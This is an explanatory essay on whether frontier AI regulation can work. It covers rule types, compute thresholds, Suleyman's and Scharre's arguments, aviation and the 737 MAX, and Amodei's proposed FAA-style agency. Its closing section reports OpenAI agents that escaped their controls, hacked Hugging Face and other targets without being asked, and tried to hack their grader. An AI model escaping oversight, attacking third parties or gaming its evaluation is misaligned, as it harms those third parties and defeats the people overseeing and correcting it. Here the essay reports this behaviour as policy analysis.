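# Calls for robust AI regulation, and the dispute over whether it can succeed

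## What regulating frontier AI means, and what would count as success

Frontier AI regulation means binding rules that governments place, or might place, on the most capable general-purpose AI models and the few companies that build them. Several of those companies have asked for such rules. People disagree about whether the rules would work, partly because "regulation" covers everything from a duty to publish a document to a cap on how fast the technology may advance.

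"Frontier" is also ambiguous. Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who held workshops on the question in 2023 with people from academia, industry and civil society, distinguished two meanings. It can mean the models at or near the cutting edge, a group whose members change as the field moves, or every model above some fixed level of danger, a group that keeps growing and eventually includes models far behind the best. They thought the first meaning more workable for a law. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives that meaning a specific cutoff, counting a general-purpose system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. A narrow program such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, falls outside that definition, though Toner and Fist warned that an advanced version could also be dangerous.

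A developer, or "lab", is a company that trains AI models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, counted five to ten frontier developers in the United States, spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars per system.

Training an AI model produces an enormous set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Some developers keep the weights on their own computers and sell access. Others publish them, creating an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and modify. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives Meta's Llama 3.3 and the Chinese DeepSeek-R1 as examples. According to the report, outside researchers can inspect such models much more deeply, but malicious people may also find them easier to misuse. Developers also cannot recall copies of weights they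 have published, which matters a great deal for regulation.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the US government body that tests frontier models. The government renamed it in 2026, and its official NIST page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its agreements with developers let it evaluate models before public release, as NIST announced in May 2026, but the agreements are voluntary. ABC News (2026) reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* that the center was allocated only $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

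### Five kinds of rule

An imaginary developer, Fenwick, wants to start selling a new model on June 1. Five kinds of rule might apply to it, ranging roughly from mild to severe.

The mildest is a transparency rule, which requires a company to publish safety plans, test results or incidents but gives regulators no power to stop a model. Under such a rule, Fenwick has to publish its plan for keeping the model from helping anyone build a biological weapon, along with the results of its own tests. If the results are alarming, Fenwick may still go ahead on June 1, provided that it reports them honestly. California already has a law of roughly this kind. A weakness of this approach is that outsiders see only what the company can safely publish. Brundage and colleagues point out that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential and need expert interpretation. *The California Report*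 adds that developers can disclose only what they know, and that they do not fully understand the risks of such a new technology.

Mandatory testing deals with part of that. Fenwick must now hand the model over for six weeks to a team that tries to make it break into a copy of a hospital's computer network, and the team sends its findings to the government. The team might be civil servants or a private firm with no ties to Fenwick, which is usually called third-party evaluation. Fenwick still decides about June 1. An executive order of June 2026 set up a similar scheme, but developers choose whether to take part. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the National Security Agency uses classified criteria to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and the government then asks participating developers for access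 to them for up to 30 days before their first release to selected partners.

Testing can also vary in depth. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check a company's safety claims against non-public information, and they grade these audits on four levels of assurance. When they wrote in January 2026, the best existing practice reached the first level, and the third and fourth were not yet technically feasible. They also warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing the systems.

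If the agency has the power to block a release, it can overrule Fenwick's decision about June 1. For example, if testers find that the model gives a beginner usable help with a dangerous pathogen, the agency can order Fenwick to keep it off the market until the problem is fixed. The release still goes ahead unless the agency blocks it, so this safeguard works only if the agency spots the danger in time and is willing to act.

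Under a licensing rule, an activity may begin only after a public body has given permission. Fenwick would have to apply before it started training and show that thieves could not easily steal the weights, and it could not start if the agency never answered. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a similar scheme, in which only developers who submit to oversight may train potentially risky systems and access to the newest AI chips could depend on taking part.

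Pacing, the last of the five, limits how fast AI capabilities advance without halting development. A hypothetical rule might forbid a developer, in any twelve months, from training a model with more than twice the computing power of its previous one. Fenwick would have to slow down even if it had a spotless record and a harmless model. Pacing therefore differs in kind from the other four, which all let a careful developer go as fast as it can.

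The ranking is rough. A license that an agency grants every applicant within a day constrains Fenwick less than a six-week test does. Severity is also a poor guide to what a government can run. In 2023 Toner and Fist judged that a duty to report to the government on large models was ready to legislate. Developers could, for example, list a model's training compute, test results and security practices in a registry. Toner and Fist thought licenses and compulsory safety measures were not ready, because nobody had settled what good practice was, agencies lacked expertise, and a heavy burden would push developers to build systems that fell just outside the rules. Some of that is three years out of date, but the concern about expertise is harder to dismiss when the federal testing body has $10 million a year.

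### What the rule attaches to

Each of these rules also needs a trigger that determines whether it applies to Fenwick. The trigger can be based on the model, what people use it for, or the company.

Laws that focus on the model have mostly relied on a compute threshold, meaning that they apply once the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model reaches a set level. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 operations, and a US executive order set one at 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) before a later administration revoked the order (Ansari, 2026, *Beyond Training*). California also uses 10^26, and its count includes the computing a developer uses to modify a model after the original training run (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA, an archive of AI laws).

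Toner and Fist gave the standard reasons for using training compute as a proxy for danger. For a given type of model, more training compute goes with more capability. Compute is also fairly easy to define, measure and verify, and training at that scale is so expensive that a threshold automatically excludes small firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the law often uses proxies, but they argue that this one is becoming less reliable. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that does better the longer it computes after a user has asked a question. It also released a much smaller version, o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length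 or tries many answers. None of the threshold regimes Ansari surveyed attaches any duty to computing done after training.

Training compute is also hard to count. It is unclear whether a training run that crashed and had to restart should count twice, or whether to include the compute used to generate artificial training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a stranger case, though it seems less strange now than it did in 2025, in which a model above the threshold discovers a more efficient design and the developer uses it to train a successor that stays below the threshold. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold also catches models that are well behind the frontier. SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, included a second condition meant to address this, that the training compute must have cost at least $100 million.

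A law could cover models based on their dangerous capabilities instead of a proxy. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a developer would then become subject to the law once it discovered that its model was dangerous, so it would have a good reason not to check.

Use-based regulation governs what people do with a model, such as deciding on loans or screening job applicants, rather than the model itself. Its supporters like that it leaves developers free to experiment. Ball and Ramakrishnan object, citing HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments wherever an AI system could materially affect someone's access to work, banking, housing or similar services. On their reading, a small business that advertised a job on social media could plausibly have had to write both documents, because the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. That reading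 is unfavorable to the bill, and a court might have rejected it. Their stronger objection is that if training has given a model a tendency to deceive people, its users can't detect or correct that tendency, and may be the ones it harms.

So they favor the third option, regulating the company. The rules could apply, for example, to companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. US law regulates drugs largely product by product, since what a manufacturer does after a pill leaves the factory does not usually make that pill riskier. But a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight, and frontier AI seems to them more like banking. A company-based rule can also cover things that are not properties of any one model, such as the theft of a secret training method, sabotage by an employee, or a powerful system that the developer uses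 internally and never sells.

This argument is persuasive as long as the frontier consists of a handful of very rich firms. But the approach would miss a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model. California's legislators conceded this in SB 53, which includes a finding that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and may call for further legislation. The statute starts from the compute threshold and then reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

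### Three meanings of "achievable"

Someone who calls AI regulation achievable may mean that legislators can agree on the rules, that a public body can make developers obey them, or that fewer people will come to harm once developers obey. Evidence for the first claim is not evidence for the other two.

A banking rule shows how they come apart. US law requires financial institutions to report transactions above $10,000. Legislators managed to agree on that, so the rule passes the first test. But, as Toner and Fist note, many people and businesses responded by breaking a large transaction into several smaller ones, each under the line. For those transactions the rule fails the second test, because the report never gets filed, and it fails the third, because whatever the money was for carries on unseen. The people with most to hide have the most reason to take the trouble. (The parallel with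 a developer that trains a model to just under 10^26 operations is the reason they brought it up.)

A rule can also pass the second test but fail the third. Fenwick might publish every document the law requires, accurately and on time, without changing how it builds models. Some scholars call pursuing disclosure without substantive change "transparency washing". *The California Report* addresses this worry only in part, by arguing that journalists, researchers and governments can use public information.

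The third test is the hardest to apply to frontier AI. SB 53 addresses single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Cars crash every day, so a road safety agency can measure whether its tests and standards reduce deaths. No comparable statistics exist for AI disasters on the scale SB 53 addresses, and a year without one would prove very little. Most of the evidence has to be indirect, such as whether developers fix the problems testers find, or how well earlier rules worked on other large technology companies.

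Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, claimed in 2023 that governments could regulate AI with frameworks that had already succeeded elsewhere (Confino, *AI's existential threat is a 'completely bonkers distraction'*). Developers have since proposed rules themselves. Some critics reply that such rules would protect the large developers and fix the wrong problems, while others find the proposals too weak and the developers' support for them unreliable. People in this debate disagree about whether rules are easy to agree on, whether anyone can enforce them on systems that change within months and come from several countries, and whether regulating the internet, one of Suleyman's precedents, did much to reduce harm.

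## The argument that AI can be regulated with methods that already work

When Will Douglas Heaven of *MIT Technology Review* interviewed Mustafa Suleyman in September 2023, Suleyman ran Inflection AI, a start-up with a chatbot called Pi. Heaven's introduction, which OODA Loop (2023) excerpted, describes Suleyman as calling for robust regulation and not expecting it to be hard to achieve. "We're totally going to be able to regulate it," Suleyman told Heaven, and he called the panic about it "just nonsense". He never set the argument out in order, but the remarks that Confino reports amount to something like this:

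1. Governments have successfully regulated technologies that were once new, including aviation and the internet.
2. Safety rules helped the airlines, because people who did not trust airplanes would not have bought tickets.
3. Governments can set limits that an AI system must not cross, if necessary by making rules about its code.
4. Governments can get direct access to developers, to check that they respect the limits.
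5. Governments can reserve the most dangerous activity, letting an AI system improve itself, for license holders, as they do with handling anthrax.
6. So governments can regulate AI, with frameworks that have worked before.

The argument holds only if AI resembles airplanes or websites in whatever made the old rules work, and Suleyman did not argue that it does. His internet examples, which included spam and online drug sales, drew immediate doubt. The journalist Battelle (2023), in *On AI*, called the American record of regulating digital platforms "notoriously ineffectual". Aviation is therefore the stronger precedent.

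The claims about AI itself vary widely in how demanding they are, and some of the proposed limits are easy to write down. Suleyman listed several that month on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. He wanted audits of the size of each developer's latest model, and rules against models that coach people in making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. He also wanted chatbots kept out of elections entirely, so that a voter could not even ask Pi how two candidates differed. He accepted that this would deprive people of some useful information. A legislature could pass any of these limits, and an inspector could check the last one by asking a chatbot to compare two candidates.

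It is harder to make a limit hold against every way of asking. An elevator engineer can install a switch that cuts the power whenever the doors are open. AI developers have no such switch because they train a model's behavior instead of writing it out, so they train the model to refuse and then test whether it does. Suleyman cited Pi as evidence that this could work. He told 80,000 Hours that none of the known tricks for getting round a chatbot's rules worked on Pi, and he invited listeners to send in any that did. But he partly attributed this to Inflection's deliberate choice to make Pi narrow, such as by not having it write code. Narrowing an AI system is a good way to make it safer, but Pi's success is little evidence about systems sold on their ability to do nearly anything. *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that in December 2026 Suleyman was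 predicting that AI models would outperform people at many or most digital office tasks by 2028 at the latest.

Suleyman had spent ten years trying to get outsiders a say inside DeepMind and Google, and mostly failed. He told 80,000 Hours that Google appointed an ethics board of nine outside members, who could not legally block a technology and would see only what the company chose to show them. The board lasted about a week. Critics objected to one member's past remarks about gay and transgender people, other members resigned, and Google gave up on the idea. Soon afterwards, DeepMind's parent company grew nervous and dropped a plan to spin DeepMind off with a legal duty to consider everyone its work affected. Suleyman also doubted that visiting academics would make good inspectors, since a young researcher who has seen one lab's secrets may take a job at another a year later. He preferred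 the security consultants whom companies already pay to break into their systems, and who stay in business by keeping quiet about what they find.

These failures probably strengthen Suleyman's case for regulation. A company can end an oversight board that exists by its permission once the board becomes inconvenient, but an inspector with statutory powers doesn't need that permission. The failures also suggest that "direct access" would take more work than the phrase implies.

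The anthrax comparison is looser, and Suleyman put a "maybe" in front of it. An American laboratory that wants to keep anthrax bacteria has to register with the government, submit its staff to FBI checks, keep an inventory and admit inspectors. Inspectors can check compliance because anthrax is a particular organism in a particular freezer. Self-improvement is harder to inspect because it is an activity without clear boundaries. If a model writes some of the software used to train the next model, or selects the training data, a licensing agency would have to decide whether that counts as self-improvement. A rule that included such work might cover much of the developer's engineering department.

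### The warning Suleyman gave the same month

Suleyman had published a much gloomier book that September, *The Coming Wave*, written with Michael Bhaskar. It is about containment, meaning the technical, social and legal means of keeping a technology under control. In an excerpt, *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, Suleyman (2023) wrote that containment "is not, on the face of it, possible" and yet must be. To the argument that governments had done all this before with "cars, planes, and medicines", he replied, "If only it were that simple." He wrote that regulators prepare for what they can anticipate, and that every country wants both to restrain AI and to be ahead in it. Suleyman answered "Yes, exactly" when an interviewer for Marketplace's *It’s imperative* (2023) asked whether the book argued for containment while also making the case that it was, to some extent, impossible.

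Much of this is compatible with what he told Heaven. He defined containment to Marketplace as the ability to slow or stop any technology at any point in its development or use, which is far more than regulation usually achieves. Governments regulate cars, for example, but nobody supposes that they could now stop people from driving. The excerpt calls regulation essential but not enough, so a reader could accept both that governments can regulate AI and that regulation will not contain it.

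Suleyman also told 80,000 Hours that the near-term problem was people misusing AI, and that systems running out of human control were perhaps a decade off. Rules good enough to deal with misuse could easily fail against uncontrolled systems. When he dismissed existential risk as a distraction in the interview with Heaven, he was partly giving advice on how to persuade people. He said talk of superintelligence had put policymakers off for years, while talk of misuse got their attention. When the 80,000 Hours interviewer pressed him about AI systems developing goals of their own, he apologized for seeming to trivialize the problem, explained that he had been talking about tactics, and said ten times as many people should be working on it.

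The statements conflict on how hard regulation would be. The book excerpt concludes that the disputes over the European Union's AI Act show "how hard and complex any form of regulation is". Gordon (2023) reports in *U.S. should use Nvidia’s powerful chips as a ‘chokepoint’* that, a few days before the excerpt came out, Suleyman put the odds of the United States passing AI legislation at "very low". Those views are hard to reconcile with the remark that robust regulation would not be hard, though that remark was Heaven's summary and not a quotation. The most charitable reading is that Suleyman thought a determined government could regulate AI with existing tools, and left aside whether any government was determined.

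Suleyman's later statements are in tension with his support for licensing self-improvement. In 2023 Inflection was not working on self-improvement, and he told 80,000 Hours that he would step back from it when the time came. By November 2025 he was head of AI at Microsoft and launching a team to build superintelligence, which Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* promised to keep "within limits". He said in Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) that performance gains would come from recursive self-improvement (RSI), adding that "we are also pursuing RSI, and we should." A supporter of licensing can pursue self-improvement without contradiction, because a license permits an activity as well as restricting it, but Microsoft had gone ahead while the United States had no such license.

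In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct under which its AI must never resist correction or shutdown and must communicate in ways people can understand, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Suleyman had described similar limits to Heaven, but Microsoft set these for itself. Suleyman also called on leading developers to disclose their models' capabilities to responsible third parties, but he still saw several obstacles to placing outside evaluators inside the labs, as Herrera (2026) reported in *Microsoft AI chief*. Three years on, nobody had settled who would be neutral, what the evaluators would do, when they would start or how regulators would fit in, which is most of what "direct access" would have to mean.

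Suleyman's tone has changed as well. "If we can't align it we should not build it," he said in an interview quoted in The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026), and a week later he described safety, alignment and containment as "the only thing that matters". Lichtenberg reports that Microsoft deliberately stays two or three months behind the frontier. On regulation, Suleyman has become less emphatic. In Gao's *Microsoft AI chief says regulation is not a bad thing* (2026), he says people should not automatically see it as bad, a weaker claim than his earlier "totally". In December 2026 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was urging Congress to pass safety legislation the following year, according to Common Dreams' *Top Microsoft Exec Says ‘World Capitals Will Soon Be Outrun’* (2026), so on American legislation, at least, Suleyman's pessimism in 2023 was more accurate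 than his optimism.

### Controlling the chips

Paul Scharre, a defense analyst, reaches a similar conclusion in *Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think* (2024), but his argument rests on hardware and does not depend on anyone's ability to set limits on a model's behavior. Training the most capable models takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, running for months in enormous data centers. When he wrote, factories in Taiwan made all of the chips used for the most advanced models, and they depended on technology from Japan, the Netherlands and the United States. The Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. So a government can look for chips and data centers to find out who is training a powerful model, and only a few governments need to cooperate to control the hardware.

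Scharre proposes restricting access to chips at three levels. Countries could buy the chips only if they had rules for governing computing hardware. There, only authorized data-center companies could acquire chips in large numbers, and only licensed AI companies could use enough of them to train the most dangerous models. Authorities would track the chips and know who was using them. Some of these controls were already in place or proposed in 2024. The United States had banned sales of the most advanced chips to China and had proposed making cloud companies identify foreign customers and report some large training runs. All three supplier countries restricted exports of chip-making equipment.

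His precedent is nuclear power. By controlling enriched uranium and plutonium, governments let 32 countries run nuclear power plants while only nine have nuclear weapons. Suleyman had considered the same precedent a year earlier and thought it a poor fit. Nuclear weapons are expensive, complicated and involve dangerous radioactive materials, he told Marketplace, while AI software keeps getting cheaper and millions of people can get hold of it. (He also said that the number of nuclear powers had fallen to seven. Scharre's nine is the usual count.)

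They are mostly talking about different stages. Training a frontier model is a bit like enriching uranium, in that it needs a large, expensive, conspicuous plant, but copying the finished model doesn't. Scharre acknowledges that anyone can modify a model after its developer releases it, and that people can quickly remove its safeguards. His chip controls therefore work best if licensed companies also keep their most dangerous models private and prevent their theft.

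Suleyman himself liked using chips as leverage. In the interview that Gordon describes, he called Nvidia's processors "an incredibly practical chokepoint" and wanted the US government to make every buyer agree to at least the voluntary safety promises that seven AI companies, including Inflection, had made at the White House that July. This would have been simpler than Scharre's system but much weaker, since a buyer could agree and then do very little.

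The chokepoint would not last forever. In 2023 Suleyman told Marketplace that about 20 organizations could train such models, and that within a decade 200 million people might, because computing was getting cheaper so fast. The 200 million figure is speculative, but he gave 80,000 Hours a more concrete example. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, and three years later developers were getting similar abilities from models with about 1.5 or 2 billion. He noted that the total computing needed for training had not fallen nearly as much, which supports Scharre's argument. On this evidence, chip controls could delay the spread of a given capability by some years, though smugglers and foreign chipmakers would shorten the delay.

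Controlling chips also doesn't settle what the rules should require. Scharre wants licenses to go to "trusted" companies and training to be "safe and secure", but someone would still have to decide what a company must do to earn that trust. A government could control every chip in the world without knowing the answer. Scharre's proposal would be very useful for enforcement, because it gives an agency an effective penalty to threaten developers with, but whether it makes anyone safer depends on what the agency requires of them.

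### Supervising a handful of companies

The small number of frontier developers is a reason to think regulation could work. If the count of five to ten American companies mentioned earlier is about right, an agency could assign a permanent team to each. Inspectors would get to know the company, its computer systems and the people who run its safety tests. No company could plausibly claim that it was too small to afford compliance, and none could hide from the agency. Food safety inspectors, by contrast, have to cover hundreds of thousands of restaurants and may see each one for an hour a year.

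Scharre's hardware argument partly explains why the number is so small. He writes that the cost of computing is pushing the industry toward an oligopoly, which he considers bad for society and for business. He wants governments to provide computing to universities and start-ups, and suggests an international center modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, which has 23 participating countries. His plan would let more people use powerful AI under supervision. But spreading the ability to build it would also create more companies to watch.

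The people making this argument may also benefit from it. Suleyman, who wanted limits on the open release of future models, conceded to 80,000 Hours that this was "a bit of a total conflict of interest" coming from someone who had raised so much money to build closed ones. He hoped that other people would make the case too. (The interviewer, who did not run an AI company, obliged.)

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described another limit in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He said in July 2026 that within 18 months, open-source models beyond any government's control might have the hacking abilities then causing alarm, along with far graver biological and nuclear ones. Hassabis still expected danger from the major labs' more powerful future models, so supervising them would be worthwhile, but it would cover each capability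 only until open models had it too. Suleyman estimated in 2023 that open models would stay two to three years behind the frontier, and he agreed that restricting their release would be "insanely hard". A supervisor who finds a dangerous capability in a leading lab's model would therefore have two to three years, or less, to help everyone else prepare for it.

Having only a few companies to supervise also creates a problem, because the regulator comes to depend on them. The history of aviation contains both the best evidence for Suleyman's argument and a very expensive example of that dependence.

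### How aviation became safe

Suleyman's claim about trust has good historical support. In 1926, Congress passed the first federal law on aviation safety, the Air Commerce Act, at the urging of the aviation industry. Its leaders believed that flying would never become a big business until the government made it safer. The act provided for aircraft inspections and pilot licenses.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of a new airliner before any American airline can carry passengers in it. The manufacturer must show, for example, that the wings can bear one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. Any single kind of failure that would destroy the aircraft must be expected less than about once in a billion hours of flying. The FAA then separately approves the factory, each finished airplane, the airline and the pilots, and each of these approvals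 is a form of licensing in the sense used earlier.

Oversight continues after approval. Manufacturers must report certain kinds of dangerous failure in their products to the FAA within 24 hours of discovering them. Airlines must immediately report accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the FAA. The NTSB investigates the cause, often using the recorders that airliners must carry, and recommends changes. It cannot make rules, but the FAA must reply to its recommendations. If the FAA agrees, it can order every American operator of the affected model to fix the problem or stop flying it.

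Pilots and controllers can also report mistakes that did not end in a crash. In 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood an ambiguous instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people on board. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system open to everyone in aviation, and the FAA generally does not punish people for accidental violations they report promptly.

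Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight had fallen about 39-fold, from about 1 in 350,000 per passenger boarding between 1968 and 1977 to 1 in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. No American passenger airline had a major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025.

Regulation was only one of the reasons flying became safer. Engines became more reliable, simulators improved, and airlines had their own reasons to avoid crashes. These are hard to separate from the rules, though, because regulators often required airlines to adopt the improvements. After the TWA crash, for instance, the FAA made airliners carry a device that warns pilots when they get too close to the ground.

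The long American run ended when an airliner and an Army helicopter collided over the Potomac River, killing 67 people. The NTSB then reviewed records of flights at the nearby airport from October 2021 to December 2024 and found 85 times when a helicopter and an airliner had passed less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The warning signs had been in the data for years, but collecting reports does not help much if nobody acts on them.

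### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was an updated version of an old airliner, with larger engines that changed how it handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor and could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. In October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air flight gave a false reading, and the software kept forcing the nose down until the plane crashed into the sea. The same failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

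The FAA had certified the airplane, but Boeing employees had done much of the checking. American law lets the agency delegate certification work to a manufacturer's own staff, who act on its behalf while the manufacturer pays them. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 such people at Boeing. The arrangement is sensible in that Boeing's engineers know far more about its airplanes than civil servants do, but it meant that the FAA's understanding of the airplane depended heavily on what Boeing told it. During development, Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful as originally planned, and key FAA staff did not find out. Boeing also got the FAA's permission to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. In 2020 a committee of the House of Representatives concluded that Boeing had concealed crucial information and that the delegation system had inherent conflicts of interest.

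The FAA's response to the first crash was in some ways worse. Its own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have more than 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the airplane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. After the second crash, China's regulator grounded the MAX within a day, and the FAA followed two days later.

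This counts against the idea that a few large companies are easy to supervise. The FAA had supervised the only American manufacturer of large airliners for decades and spent well over $1 billion a year on safety oversight, yet it missed a change to a component that could bring the airplane down. An AI regulator would start with much less, as the US government's testing center has only $10 million a year. The regulator would also face strong pressure to let AI developers do their own checking, and the reason would again be sensible, since developers know more about their models than anyone outside does.

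Aviation had other safeguards when certification failed. Investigators recovered the flight recorders and identified the software's role, foreign regulators acted without waiting for the Americans, and the airplane stayed out of service in the United States for 20 months. In 2020, Congress tightened the rules on delegating certification work. An AI law that copied only certification, with developers' employees doing the work, would adopt the part that failed without the other safeguards.

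### Where AI differs from airplanes

The trust argument is weaker for AI than it was for airlines. A nervous passenger in 1926 could take the train, so airlines lost money when flying looked dangerous. If an AI model helps someone start an epidemic, most of the victims will never have been the developer's customers, so they will have had no business to withdraw. Customers can stop using a chatbot that gives them bad advice, but they have much less reason to leave a developer over a small risk to everybody else. Hundreds of millions of people also started using chatbots before any government had certified one.

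Engineers also understand airplanes better than anyone understands large AI models. They can calculate the load at which a wing should break, then bend a real one until it snaps and compare. A developer can test a model on thousands of questions, but no theory can predict from the model's parameters how it will answer the next one. The figure of one failure in a billion hours would be meaningless for a model today, because nobody knows how to calculate it. The FAA also approves a fixed design and requires new approval for significant changes, while AI developers revise their models all the time.

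Many aviation rules exist because people died in a particular crash. Learning from accidents is tolerable in aviation because an airplane's capacity limits how many people a crash is likely to kill. The worst AI accidents that developers worry about may have no such limit, and a regulator can't count on a second chance to get the rules right.

An excerpt from *The Coming Wave* gives a rough way to consider these differences together, by listing questions about how easily a technology can be contained. They include whether it has one purpose or many, whether it consists of atoms or bits, how fast it is getting cheaper, whether it can operate without human supervision and how much strategic advantage it gives a country. An airliner is easy to contain by nearly all of these measures, since it carries people and cargo, costs tens of millions of dollars or more, and can't be downloaded. AI is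 hard to contain by nearly all of them. Suleyman names one exception himself. Chips need specialized materials, machines and knowledge that few organizations have, which makes AI easier to contain in the near term. His checklist therefore supports Scharre's argument better than it supports the comparison with aviation.

AI does have some advantages over aviation. When a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can record what it does and withdraw it everywhere within minutes, which is much easier than grounding a fleet. AI is also having smaller accidents, like those from which aviation learned so much. Herrera mentions agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. According to Gao, Suleyman praised OpenAI in September 2026 for disclosing a safety incident. Airlines, by contrast, must report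 crashes by law.

Incident reporting and investigation would probably carry over to AI better than any other part of the aviation system. Developers would have to report such incidents, and an independent body would investigate them and warn other developers. The investigators would need access to the developer's records, the expertise to interpret them, and an agency willing to act on what they found, but they would not need a complete theory of how AI models work.

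## The rules that AI developers have proposed

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for licensing, one of the strictest kinds of rule. He wanted a new federal agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability and revoke the license of any company that broke safety standards. Congress never created the agency. Altman also proposed audits by independent experts and specific tests, such as whether a model could copy itself onto other computers.

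Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI employees and makes the Claude models, preferred to start with lighter rules. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. In 2023 and 2024, the company expected AI to become capable of helping to make biological weapons or of behaving dangerously without being asked to, but it could not tell what form these dangers would take or how to test for them. A law written that early might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, and a similar federal standard, hoping that the disclosures would provide evidence for stricter rules later.

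### An aviation agency for AI

By June 2026, Amodei thought that evidence had arrived. The main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from that spring that was good enough at hacking to threaten banks and critical infrastructure. He expected biological risks to follow soon and proposed a regulator like the FAA.

The plan covers models trained with more than a set amount of compute. An outside tester would test each one for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Developers would also have to protect their weights from theft, pay people to try to break in, and report safety incidents promptly. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release. Amodei would limit this power to the four dangers and add protections against political favoritism,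 since an official who could stop any model for any reason could also punish a company whose chatbot had embarrassed the government.

The testers could be civil servants, as at the FAA, or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. Supporters call the private version a "regulatory market". Private testers can pay salaries that attract people who understand the models, but a developer that chooses its own tester may choose a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many bad ones. Government inspection of the testers is supposed to prevent this, so the government would still need some experts of its own.

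The comparison with the FAA is also inexact. The FAA has to approve an aircraft design in advance, and Amodei comes close to this when he writes in one place that regulators should block models that fail to meet high standards. But under the specific terms of his proposal, the government has to determine that a model is too dangerous before it can act. A model can therefore go on sale when the evidence is unclear, whereas an airliner could not fly. The license Altman proposed in 2023 was stricter in this respect.

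Amodei wrote that governments may need more aggressive measures if AI systems come to resemble nuclear material more than airplanes, but he didn't want to design those measures before the danger was clear.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The June plan focused on the moment of release, but that summer unreleased OpenAI agents caused the best-known AI safety incident to date.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) gives a rough timeline. (So8res is Nate Soares's screen name, and all three want to stop the development of superintelligence altogether.) Agents began to escape OpenAI's controls in May and soon reached the internet. They became more active online in June and started hacking other companies, including Hugging Face, in July. OpenAI disclosed the problem at the end of July. In August, an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models,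 showed it was much worse than the first announcements had implied.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, stresses how the agents behaved. They attacked targets unrelated to their task, without being asked to. Some sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. They also tried to hack the "grader", the program that scored their work. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that a more capable group with the same tendencies might, within 6 to 12 months, take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

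That is a forecast by a competitor of OpenAI. However, Amodei also wrote that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every developer should act as if this one had happened to it.

The incident shows two weaknesses in a rule that applies only at release. A pre-release test would have come too late, because OpenAI's agents did the damage before the company offered them to anyone. A regulator relying on the company's own reports would have learned of the escape about two months after it started. Amodei's later proposals address both problems.

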